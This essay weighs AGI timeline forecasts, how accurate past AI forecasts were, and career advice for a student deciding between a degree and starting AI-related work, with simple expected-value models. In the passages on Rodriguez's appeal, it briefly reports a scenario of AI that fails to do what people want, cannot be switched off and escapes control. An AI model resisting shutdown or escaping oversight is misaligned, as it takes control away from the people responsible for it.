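Forecasting questions have to settle quickly, because an organiser needs dozens of settled questions per person to tell skill from luck, and forecasters need results to learn from. A hundred ten-year questions written today would give their first full results in December 2036. One shock, such as a pandemic, could also change many of the outcomes at once, so the questions would count as far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

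Old predictions are of limited use for checking how accurate long-range forecasts have been. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that many are too vague to score. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

Superforecasters do predict better than ordinary forecasters over a span of months. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The student's graduation is much more than 300 days away.

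In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions ranging from the next few years to 2100, so that their short-run accuracy could be compared with their long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to settle. The most accurate participants had similar views on long-term risks to everyone else, so short-run accuracy doesn't help to decide between low and high estimates of danger. The next group of questions settles in 2030.

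### AI forecasts that have already settled

Four of the same tournament's questions about AI abilities now have answers. Three were about scores on the tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group thought the actual result was.

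| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, but they weren't too cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide companies would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and simply extending the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster.

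How badly the AI results reflect on superforecasters depends on whether the superforecasters made four separate mistakes or one. If the four outcomes were independent, the probabilities they gave would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would be a strong reason not to trust their method on AI again. If one cause, such as unexpectedly good language models, determined all four outcomes, the combined chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting researchers see 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated failure and expect forecasts to do better later. Others think that the usual method, starting from how often things happened in the past, works less well for AI than extending trends in computing power.

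Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026, many of them from the expert panel whose AGI dates appear above:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
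| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
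| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Revenue here means the current rate projected over a full year. The maths result was a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a reward of $1 million each. The 2054 date was the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, and it was about 28 years too late. Even this summer, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem this year.

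In Todd's ranking, the general public did about as badly as the superforecasters, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon rather than too late. Events they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*, so an event the scenario placed a year after publication would arrive after 13 to 17 months. That would make it one of the most accurate forecasts, although the project was grading its own scenario.

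Todd is also assessing his own forecasts. Writing for 80,000 Hours in March 2025, he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also belongs to the panel and chose which forecasts to compare. He does report his misses. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were much too low. The greater risk is in the choice of measures, because most are test scores or revenue, where AI has done unusually well. It is also easy for someone who already thought AGI might be close to conclude that he was too cautious.

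Other reviews find smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts of scores at the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters for 2025 underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Todd expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, so he was more cautious than the forecasters in the survey Epoch AI reviewed, and most of the panel was even more cautious.

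Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that 352 AI scientists had predicted for 32 milestones six years earlier, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Metaculus users have done less well on yes-or-no questions about AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a Brier score of 0.207 for their combined forecast, only a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

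### From missed benchmarks to the date of AGI

If forecasts for FrontierMath were years too late, that is some evidence, though not proof, that forecasts for AGI are years too late as well. People who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics and programming probably did so because they underestimated the pace of AI research, and that pace also affects when AGI will arrive.

But the same forecasters did well on the outcomes most relevant to the student's decision. Most of them expected little effect on total employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that the effect has been small. Someone who expected mass unemployment by the end of 2026 because of test scores in 2025 would have been wrong.

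Small effects so far are only weak evidence that AGI is far away. Employers take time to adopt new tools, and Todd expected most of the economy to continue much as normal even while thinking AGI might arrive by 2030. Revenue, which depends on what customers will pay, has also been higher than forecast.

A rough calculation shows how the two pieces of evidence combine. Suppose the student starts with a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035 and makes these guesses:

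| What has happened | How likely if AI can do office work by 2035 | How likely if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI beat most benchmark forecasts | 80% | 40% |
| Employment had changed little by late 2026 | 80% | 95% |

The benchmark results are twice as likely in the first case, so they raise the 50% to 67%. The employment figures then lower it to 63%. If the student instead thinks that test scores have little to do with office work and changes the 40% to 70%, the two pieces of evidence almost cancel out and the final answer becomes 49%. The result depends mainly on how closely test scores track real work. The company usage data collected by Naam suggest that this link is weaker than many forecasters assumed.

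This kind of adjustment makes sense only for forecasts that predate the surprises, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The expert panel answered in spring, after some of the progress but before the September maths result. Lifland and colleagues' November dates already reflect nearly all of this evidence, so moving them earlier again would count it twice.

### What the swings in medians show

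Forecasters who repeatedly publish AGI dates have changed direction twice in about three years. FutureSearch finds that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Todd moved earlier. At the start of 2026, the forecasts moved earlier again.

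A forecast should respond to news, even if that means changing direction, but the direction of its revisions shouldn't be predictable. If someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and fully expects to say 60% after the next few AI releases, they already have a reason to say 60%. FutureSearch's author admits to a feeling about which way the next revision will go, which suggests that the published figure lagged behind the author's beliefs.

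The forecasters also follow the same companies and read each other's work, so when ten of them shift their forecasts in the same direction, the student gets much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would provide. FutureSearch links the changes of direction to which companies were in the news, and links the latest change to Anthropic's progress.

The size of the swings gives a rough idea of how much precision to expect. The median on Metaculus's general AI question moved more than three years later during 2025, then came back by about ten months. These shifts were well within the forecasters' own uncertainty, since the middle half of their forecast in early 2025 ran from 2026 to 2038. But a plan that makes sense with a median of 2030 and fails with one of 2033 would have gone from good to bad within a year.

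### AI forecasters and the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. These systems use ordinary language models, with extra software that helps them search for evidence, split up a question and compare answers. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at one company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped, but the Cup and other tests also suggest that AI can forecast well. In July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions.

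In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than strict contests. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a more formal comparison from spring 2026, in which professional forecasters still beat the AIs. One question was what the average US petrol price would be in April.

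All the Cup's questions settled by September too. The win is good evidence that AI can gather information and judge probabilities over a few months, but not that it can forecast 2035 or 2050, where the human record is already thin. Astral Codex Ten reports that AIs, like humans, have underestimated AI progress. Telling an AI to assume that AGI is close doesn't help much because, according to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, it then gives higher numbers on every AI question without working through what would follow.

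AI forecasting systems will still answer long-range questions in detail. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one took five minutes to estimate the chance of halving the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. It answered 7% and gave a sensible list of obstacles, but nobody can score that forecast for 14 years.

AI could eventually provide a faster test. Developers can already give a system only the information available on a past date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. A model trained only on information from 1997 or earlier could answer Tetlock's questions about borders and nuclear weapons, and researchers could score its forecasts for all 25 years the same day. They would have to make sure that no later information had leaked into its training data, and a model that forecasts border changes well might not forecast AGI well. If the student asks one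 of today's systems for an AGI date, its September win is not a reason to prefer that date to the expert panel's.

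## What advisers say about when to start

No forecaster has a good enough record for the student to plan around a single date. Career advisers recommend anything from applying for jobs before Christmas to starting a five-year PhD. Most of their published advice is for people who want to influence how AI turns out, and much of it comes from 80,000 Hours, whose staff have published several different dates since early 2025.

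### 80,000 Hours and AGI by 2030

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also produced a lot of advice on other causes. Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on 20 March, that nearly all its new work would aim to help people make the arrival of AGI go well. It made this change because AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and people could still influence laws and norms.

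To support that date, 80,000 Hours cited the combined forecast on Metaculus, an Epoch AI analysis of the limits to scaling, the views of people inside AI companies, and a review of the arguments for and against early AGI. The Metaculus median was then April 2030, so the advice followed the forecast closely.

When one reader objected that the Metaculus question was a poor test for AGI, an 80,000 Hours staff member agreed, and said it was there mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, the organisation used a Google DeepMind definition that is much easier to meet than the expert panel's test. It requires AI to do at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

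By late 2025 the Metaculus median had moved to 2033. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". In a footnote to the current version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation gives 2030–2035 a higher probability than the years before 2030. It gives each period less than half, so its median date is later than 2030.

The recommendation stayed the same when the forecast date for AGI changed. This is consistent, because the argument depends only on AGI plausibly arriving soon, which was still the case. But it also means the student can't treat the advice as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

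Some readers objected to 80,000 Hours' narrower focus on AI even if the forecast date was right. One said that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whatever they think about AGI. 80,000 Hours replied that such work was still valuable, that it would keep covering the work where it helped AI go better, and that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

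### The call to spend 2027 on AI safety

The most urgent advice comes from Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In a piece subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety", which 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists under 30 November, she asks people who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

Rodriguez addresses people who already think superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might be a year or two away. Many of them have spent years building career capital or putting off a career change. Rodriguez's request also applies to people who would have to leave other valuable work, such as preventing malaria.

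Rodriguez thinks AI companies may soon hand their research over to their own models. In that case, the world could reach a "point of no return" within 12 to 18 months (between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028). By then companies could have models that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want and can't be switched off. Rodriguez gives no probability for this and accepts that there may be more time.

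The main named example is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier this year thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away but has recently suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, although Lifland and colleagues changed theirs in the same direction in November.

Rodriguez relies on Claire Zabel, who leads work on short timelines at the funder Coefficient Giving, for advice on what to do. Zabel recommends influencing AI companies, working on policy that can change quickly, or doing safety research that produces useful results soon. Zabel also points out that someone who needs three months to change careers has only nine useful months left in a year, so each further month of waiting uses up a large share of the remaining time.

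Rodriguez acknowledges that employers want people who already understand the field and can work without much supervision, and that people who start preparing for a switch fairly often drop out when they see how much work it takes. The advice therefore suits an experienced manager or programmer better than someone who would spend most of 2027 learning the basics.

Wiblin, another 80,000 Hours host, was more cautious in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July. Wiblin warned that programming is only one part of AI research, and that progress on the long, messy tasks AI companies also depend on could lag behind it by many years. Wiblin had already made one mistake this year by publishing an explanation of why experts' AGI dates were getting later just as they began to get earlier. The METR report on Anthropic came out between Wiblin's episode and Rodriguez's appeal,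 so new evidence may explain part of the difference in tone.

A forum post from the summer of 2026 gives similar advice to people in AI policy. The writer thinks AI will probably be able to do all AI research without people in around four years, with about a 10% chance that it can within one. Influence in an ordinary career builds slowly over 30 years or more, but the writer expects most of the influence in AI policy to come in a few short periods when governments suddenly have to act, as they did over COVID in March 2020.

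The writer therefore advises people to do useful policy work now, stay close to decision-makers, and rethink their plans every few months. On these assumptions, the writer thinks it makes no sense to spend six years on a PhD before doing anything useful. But shorter training can still be worthwhile, because the writer has seen people go from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow policy subject in 12 months.

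### Todd's three scenarios and the year of greatest impact

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives less urgent advice to younger people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026, he described three ways AI might develop:

1. AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
2. Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
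3. Current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

Todd takes the first scenario seriously. As Qureshi, the interviewer, summarises it, forecasters he trusts gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

Some people argue that everyone should plan for the first scenario, even if it isn't the most likely. They say the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would count for more, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could do something else later. Todd replies that someone who has just started college may not even have graduated by 2029. An official who has spent ten years rising through government might have 10 or 100 times as much influence as a new graduate. A young person might therefore do more good by preparing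 for the second scenario, despite the risk of being too late.

Todd combines the two arguments. A person's ability to help grows with experience, while the value of each extra person falls as more people start working on AI. The best year to aim for is the one when ability multiplied by the value of extra help is highest. Todd describes it as the point where the two curves cross, but the highest value need not be there. By either definition, the new graduate should usually aim somewhat later than the earliest scenario. The senior official has less left to gain from training and can concentrate on the next few years.

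The AI podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* published another interview with Todd, *Your Biggest Lever*, on 26 May. In it, he suggests asking when one's own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive. For someone working on AI, that peak will probably come in the years just before and after AGI. If the change is gradual, there could be useful work for another 10 or 15 years.

Todd therefore recommends planning over at least five to ten years. He mentions a post by Ajeya Cotra about whether to get married, which put the expected length of a marriage at ten years, allowing for the chance that AI makes the world too strange to plan for. Todd thinks ten years is a little long for career planning. Even over five years, he thinks it is worth spending one year on training that makes a person 20% more productive.

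In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests learning the basics of the field, talking to people who work in it, and then applying widely for jobs and fellowships, which last from three months to two years. He says someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in government, a start-up or another cause, or can help from their existing job.

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research planned his career in two stages. He would act as if there were four years before AGI was close enough to change his work substantially, and another three before AI had transformed the world beyond recognition. He deliberately made the first stage shorter than his median estimate. He still compared the coming year to the first year of college, when each month is only about 2% of the degree, and set aside a fifth of his effort for learning things with no immediate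 use.

Shlegeris's first stage ends in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace human AI researchers. If they are right, his plan, which was meant to err on the early side, will have been timed about right. The plan still left room to learn, because four years is long enough for much of what someone learns to become useful.

### The argument over PhDs

In early 2023 an adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the decision to do a PhD depends little on AI timelines. The adviser's example was a Metaculus question with a median AGI date of July 2027. Forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027 and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029. Taken literally, these forecasts implied that a six-year delay would leave a career with about 45% of its value, so a PhD that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would be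 worth it.

The adviser then warned against taking the figures literally and gave two better arguments. PhD students do research, so the six years aren't lost, and how well a person suits a particular PhD can easily matter more than the exact date of AGI. One reader objected that the date still matters, because if AGI is likely to come sooner, a PhD has to suit someone better to be worth starting, and fewer people should start one. That objection seems right, though personal fit could still be the most important consideration for any one applicant.

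The most recent defence of the PhD is *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026), published on 28 September. It answers questions from anxious students in AI research and gives no date for AGI. Isola, who supervises PhD students at MIT, argues that a PhD suits a period of rapid change because its purpose is to work at the edge of what people know, and if that edge moves, the student can move with it. Isola also argues that the skills transfer to other work.

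Isola thinks becoming an expert will take nearly as long as it does now, because the human brain limits how fast people learn. Isola also thinks society will want experts who can check what AI does. Isola's reply to a student who hears that AI will cure cancer in N years is that many people will need treatment before then, and "What if N years becomes 10N?"

Some of this advice holds whenever transformative AI arrives. A person who loves research has a reason to do it even if AI will soon do it better. But the claim that human expertise will matter for a long time is a forecast. If AI replaced human researchers in 2028, someone who began a five-year PhD this autumn would still have three years to go, and there might be far fewer jobs for experts than people trained for them.

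Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, told young researchers in a talk recorded in August 2025 that he expected AI to be capable of their intellectual work in roughly two to five years (Sohl-Dickstein, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, 2025). He gave a newer version at a Stanford conference on physics and AI in June 2026, where he said that AGI might arrive within three years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026).

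A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student said they expected AGI in about three years, then described a plan to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and look for a job as a professor. Sohl-Dickstein objects to people believing in AGI "over beers" but forgetting about it when they plan their lives.

He recommends that students choose short, well-defined projects, usually in larger teams, that will still matter when they are finished. He doesn't tell them to leave their PhDs, but he wants them to avoid working hard for two years on something that a newer model could have helped them do in three days. Laboratory science may have longer, though he would be surprised if robots still couldn't do physical experiments in 10 to 15 years.

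Sohl-Dickstein also argues that since no career is safe from AI, people should choose the one they most want instead of the one that looks most secure. This goes too far for someone with few savings, because most of the forecasts leave a substantial chance that AGI comes late, and in that case the job that looks more secure is still less likely to leave them without an income.

Isola approvingly cites Sohl-Dickstein on the value of work that produces results soon, so the two agree more than their headlines suggest. A student who accepted both arguments could do a PhD made up of short projects and not count on becoming a professor. They disagree mainly about what comes afterwards. Isola expects human experts to have a lasting role, while Sohl-Dickstein doubts that today's academic careers will survive.

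Leaving a PhD for urgent work may also be hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* warns that people starting out in academia probably can't switch to AI safety without harming their chances of an academic job. Rodriguez tells people who leave work on other causes that they can return to it later, but an academic might not be able to return.

### Office work or a trade

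Most students aren't choosing a career to influence AI, and there is much less advice tied to specific dates for them. One common suggestion is to learn a trade, because AI can't yet do physical jobs such as fixing a boiler, although it can write a report. In the interview summarised by Qureshi, Todd advises against this for a student who could become, say, a management consultant. Such office jobs still pay much more than plumbing, and even if office wages fall and plumbers' wages rise, it could be a long time before plumbers earn more.

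Todd recommends looking for the parts of office work that AI finds hardest, such as managing people, dealing with clients and making decisions in messy situations. But for someone undecided between college and a trade, he says AI has strengthened the case for complex physical skills, although robots will eventually learn those too.

The advice depends on how fast wages change. Suppose an office job pays $90,000 and a trade pays $60,000. If office pay falls by 2% a year and trade pay rises by 1%, the trade pays more after about 13 years. If office pay falls by 10% a year and trade pay rises by 3%, this takes about three years.

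Todd expects a slow change at first, partly because people produce more when AI does part of their job, and employers may then want more of them. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images, and both their numbers and their pay have risen despite years of predictions that AI would replace them. Cash machines halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years, before falling once customers could bank on their phones.

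But Todd also told 80,000 Hours that the change could be abrupt. If AI does 0.5% of a job this year and that share grows eightfold each year, it does 4% next year, 32% the year after and nearly everything in the fourth year. Employment figures would show little sign of this beforehand. He expects companies to need fewer junior office workers and perhaps slightly more managers. That weakens his advice for the student, who would be applying for a junior job in 2029 if they took the degree. Whether firms are still hiring beginners matters more than how the average pay of consultants and plumbers compares.

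### How far the advice is from the forecasts

The table compares each piece of current advice, and the 2025 announcement, with the closest forecast available at the time.

| Advice | AI date behind it | Closest forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, March 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030 | Metaculus median, April 2030 | Almost none |
| 80,000 Hours, since early 2026 | AGI more likely in 2030–2035 than before 2030 | Metaculus median, 2032–2033 | Almost none |
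| Todd, May 2026 | Plan for the next five to ten years, to 2031–2036 | Metaculus median, August 2032 | Range includes the median |
| Sohl-Dickstein, June 2026 | AGI possible by mid-2029 | Metaculus median, August 2032 | About three years earlier |
| Forum post on policy careers, summer 2026 | AI does all AI research by about 2030 | Lifland's median before November, about 2030 | Almost none |
| Isola, September 2026 | None | – | – |
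| Rodriguez, November 2026 | Point of no return possible by late 2027 to mid-2028 | Lifland and colleagues, AI replaces AI researchers in 2027 | Similar date, much bigger event |

80,000 Hours followed the Metaculus forecast in 2025 and still roughly matches it. The policy writer's date matched Lifland's when the post came out, but Lifland's date is now about three years earlier, so the same reasoning would now lead to more urgent advice. Sohl-Dickstein takes his date mainly from colleagues in San Francisco, where he says people who expect AGI in ten years call that a long timeline.

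Rodriguez's date is close to the earliest published forecast, but that forecast is only for AI that can replace researchers. For a point of no return, the AI would also have to become far more capable, fail to do what people want and escape control. All of this happening by mid-2028 must be less likely than the first step alone, and Zvi puts the chance of that step at somewhat below 50% for 2027.

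Todd deliberately does not base his advice on the earliest dates, because a young person may not be able to contribute much by then. His advice is therefore less sensitive to small changes in a forecast. If the Metaculus median moved from 2032 to 2030, a new graduate might shorten their training but would still need some.

Isola's advice and the 2023 argument about PhDs are meant to hold for a wide range of AGI dates. Todd's advice about trades doesn't specify an AGI date either, but it would fail if AI took over most office work by 2028, an outcome Lifland and colleagues consider about as likely as not.

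None of these advisers plans around the forecast of the expert panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's even-odds date is about 2057, roughly 29 years after Rodriguez's 12 to 18 months end. 80,000 Hours has judged that no group's forecasts are reliable enough to rule early AGI in or out. That uncertainty is an equally good reason to prepare for early AGI and to avoid ruining one's prospects if it comes late.

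How much time the student would have left after graduating in December 2028 depends on which adviser's timeline is used. Rodriguez's point of no return could already have passed by then. Sohl-Dickstein's three years would leave about six months, the policy writer's four years about a year and a half, and Todd's range between two and a half and seven and a half years.

### What the advisers stand to gain

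80,000 Hours exists to persuade people to change careers. According to its *About* page, it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risks. Todd's interview in May opened with an advertisement for about nine jobs at 80,000 Hours, and both of his interviews promoted his new book. *The Cognitive Revolution* also carried an advertisement for Anthropic's Claude.

Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders and that it also funds some of the groups recommended in the appeal. Zabel, whose priorities Rodriguez passes on, works at Coefficient Giving, and the groups it funds would benefit from more applicants. The student therefore shouldn't count Rodriguez and Zabel as two independent opinions. These ties don't make the advice wrong, since a funder who believed AI was an emergency would naturally support both the advisers and the employers.

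Sohl-Dickstein and Isola both give advice that would bring more people into their own kind of work. Sohl-Dickstein works for a company that sells AI and hires researchers. He admitted to an audience in 2025 that he was speaking partly "selfishly" when he urged neuroscientists to study AI models. Isola runs a university laboratory, which needs PhD students.

The advisers' success stories are also selective. Todd says many people who followed 80,000 Hours' 2016 suggestion to work on AI now hold senior positions in safety research, non-profits and government. He doesn't say how many tried and gave up. Those who succeeded had ten years to gain experience, and someone starting in January 2027 may not have that long.

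The person taking the advice bears most of the loss if it turns out to be wrong. A student who turns down a degree, fails to find a safety job and then sees no AGI for 20 years loses the place and perhaps a year's income. If the student takes the degree and AI replaces junior staff before graduation, the fees have already been paid.

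## Calculating whether to start now or train first

Much of the disagreement among advisers is about how long the student will be able to do useful work and how much more useful a degree would make that work. A post on the blog Multiplier uses the example of a two-year master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, the same dates as the student's degree.

### One known date

Call a year's useful work in an entry-level job 1 unit. If the student takes the job, they produce 1 unit a year until their window closes, T years after January 2027. If they take the degree, they produce nothing for two years and then 1.4 units a year, because the training makes them 40% more effective. The two choices are equal when

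T = 1.4(T − 2), so 0.4T = 2.8 and T = 7.

If the window closes before the end of 2033, the student should start now. If it closes later, they should train first.

In the model, work done after the window closes has no value. *Broad Timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a reason for planning this way: people usually want their plans to pay off before transformative AI arrives, because it would probably disrupt any plan that would pay off later. But a disrupted plan can still be worth something. If work done after the window closed kept a tenth of its value for the rest of a 40-year career, the break-even window would fall from 7 years to about 3.3. The student should therefore decide early whether their work would lose all its value.

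### Several possible dates

Nobody knows T, so suppose the window is equally likely to last 1, 4, 10 or 25 years.

| Window | Start now | Train first | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 years | 4 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 11.2 | +1.2 |
| 25 years | 25 | 32.2 | +7.2 |
| Average | 10 | 11.55 | +1.55 |

Training first is better on average, although starting now is better in two of the four cases. The student loses at most two years of work by taking the degree, while the gain keeps growing by 0.4 units for each extra year the window stays open. The gain in the 25-year case alone is larger than the losses in the two short cases combined.

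A shortcut that works for any forecast gives the same result. A student who takes the degree gives up the useful time they would have had in 2027 and 2028, but their useful time afterwards is worth 40% more. In the table, the student can expect 1.75 useful years before the end of 2028 and 8.25 after it. They give up 1.75 units and gain 0.4 × 8.25, or 3.3, for a net gain of 1.55.

This assumes that the degree still makes the student 40% more effective in 2051. Multiplier's example ends the benefit in 2036, on the grounds that the rest of a person's CV will matter more by then. With the windows and the 40% unchanged, this limit cuts the gain in the 25-year case from 7.2 units to 1.2. The averages become 10 for starting now and 10.05 for training first, so the case for the degree almost disappears.

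### When early work counts for more

So far, a unit of work has counted equally whenever AGI arrives. Some people think it should count for more if AGI arrives soon. Let a unit of work in the 1-year and 4-year cases count w times as much as a unit in the other two. Training loses 2.2 units across the short cases and gains 8.4 across the long ones, so the choices are equal when

2.2w = 8.4, or w ≈ 3.8.

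The student should start now if they think work in the short cases matters four times as much, but train first if they think it matters three times as much.

The Multiplier post argues for weights of this kind. It notes that well-informed people respond to talk of timelines by asking "timelines to what?", and proposes as a default answer the time when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of those decisions have probably been made already, and others will come well after AI can do the work of its developers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views on timing the post mostly adopts, gives roughly a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031, but he places 60% of the decisions' total importance after 2032.

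The writer then multiplies each period's importance by an estimate of how much one person's work could achieve in it, and calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Share of decision importance | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
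| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Before the weighting, the degree is slightly better. The student would lose the 15 points that fall in 2027 and 2028 but gain 18, which is 40% of the 45 points that fall between 2029 and 2036. After the weighting, the student would lose 44 points and gain only 17, so the student should start now.

In this version, giving the period before 2029 a weight of 1.2 is enough to change the answer, compared with 3.8 in the four-window model. Most of the difference comes from ending the degree's benefit in 2036. If the benefit also ends then in the four-window model, a weight of about 1.1 is enough. How long the benefit lasts therefore matters at least as much as the weight, though people argue about it much less.

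### Is the extra weight justified?

The Multiplier post condenses Greenblatt's reasons into two. The first is neglect. If AGI takes longer, many more people, including heads of government, will start working on the problem, so each person's work will matter less. The second is that early AGI is easier to prepare for, because people already know which companies and countries would probably build it, roughly how, and who would be in office.

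The sizes of the weights have much less support. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the writer says they may be totally wrong. The writer also thinks the AI safety field already divides its effort roughly as the weighted figures suggest. If so, early AGI is less neglected than the argument assumes, and one more person would do about as much good preparing for early AGI as for later AGI.

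A commenter on *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. That is probably true of much safety research, but it is no reason to raise w, because the student's work in 2027 and 2028 already counts in full in the model when the window lasts 25 years.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives reasons both for working early and for waiting. One reason to wait, he argues, is that people have trouble foreseeing which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that another risk was more serious, that policy work would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has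 less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

That supports direct work now if AGI is close, since the student can see what they are dealing with. But it also lowers the value of starting now if the window is long. Suppose the student's first two years of work count for only a tenth as much when the window lasts 10 or 25 years. Starting now then produces 8.2 and 23.2 units instead of 10 and 25, and w has to reach about 5.5 before the student should skip the degree. The student's work in 2040 doesn't lose value in this way, because they will know much more about the problem by then. A footnote to the Multiplier post partly concedes this, saying that a master's is flexible and holds up better than research aimed at a distant and uncertain version of AGI.

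Ord lists several kinds of work that are worth more when done early:

- **Changing course.** If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it loses less by finding out now than in ten years.
- **Self-improvement.** Ord's own example is a university degree, which leaves more years to use the skills if a person takes it early.
- **Growth.** An hour spent persuading other people to help could lead to a hundred hours of their work later.
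- **Work in stages.** Some research has to happen in a fixed order, so extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this one, and the business examples he knows involve delays of a couple of years at most.

The second item favours the degree, while the first and third could favour a job, depending on the job. A student who spends 2027 recruiting others may achieve more in the long cases than one who spends it on a narrow technical problem.

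Ord was also writing in 2014, when survey respondents put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead and advised people to build up general resources first. He expected the best advice to change as AGI came closer, ending with specialist technical work. If the November forecasts are right, that last stage has already arrived, so citing his 2014 conclusion in favour of a degree would leave out part of his argument.

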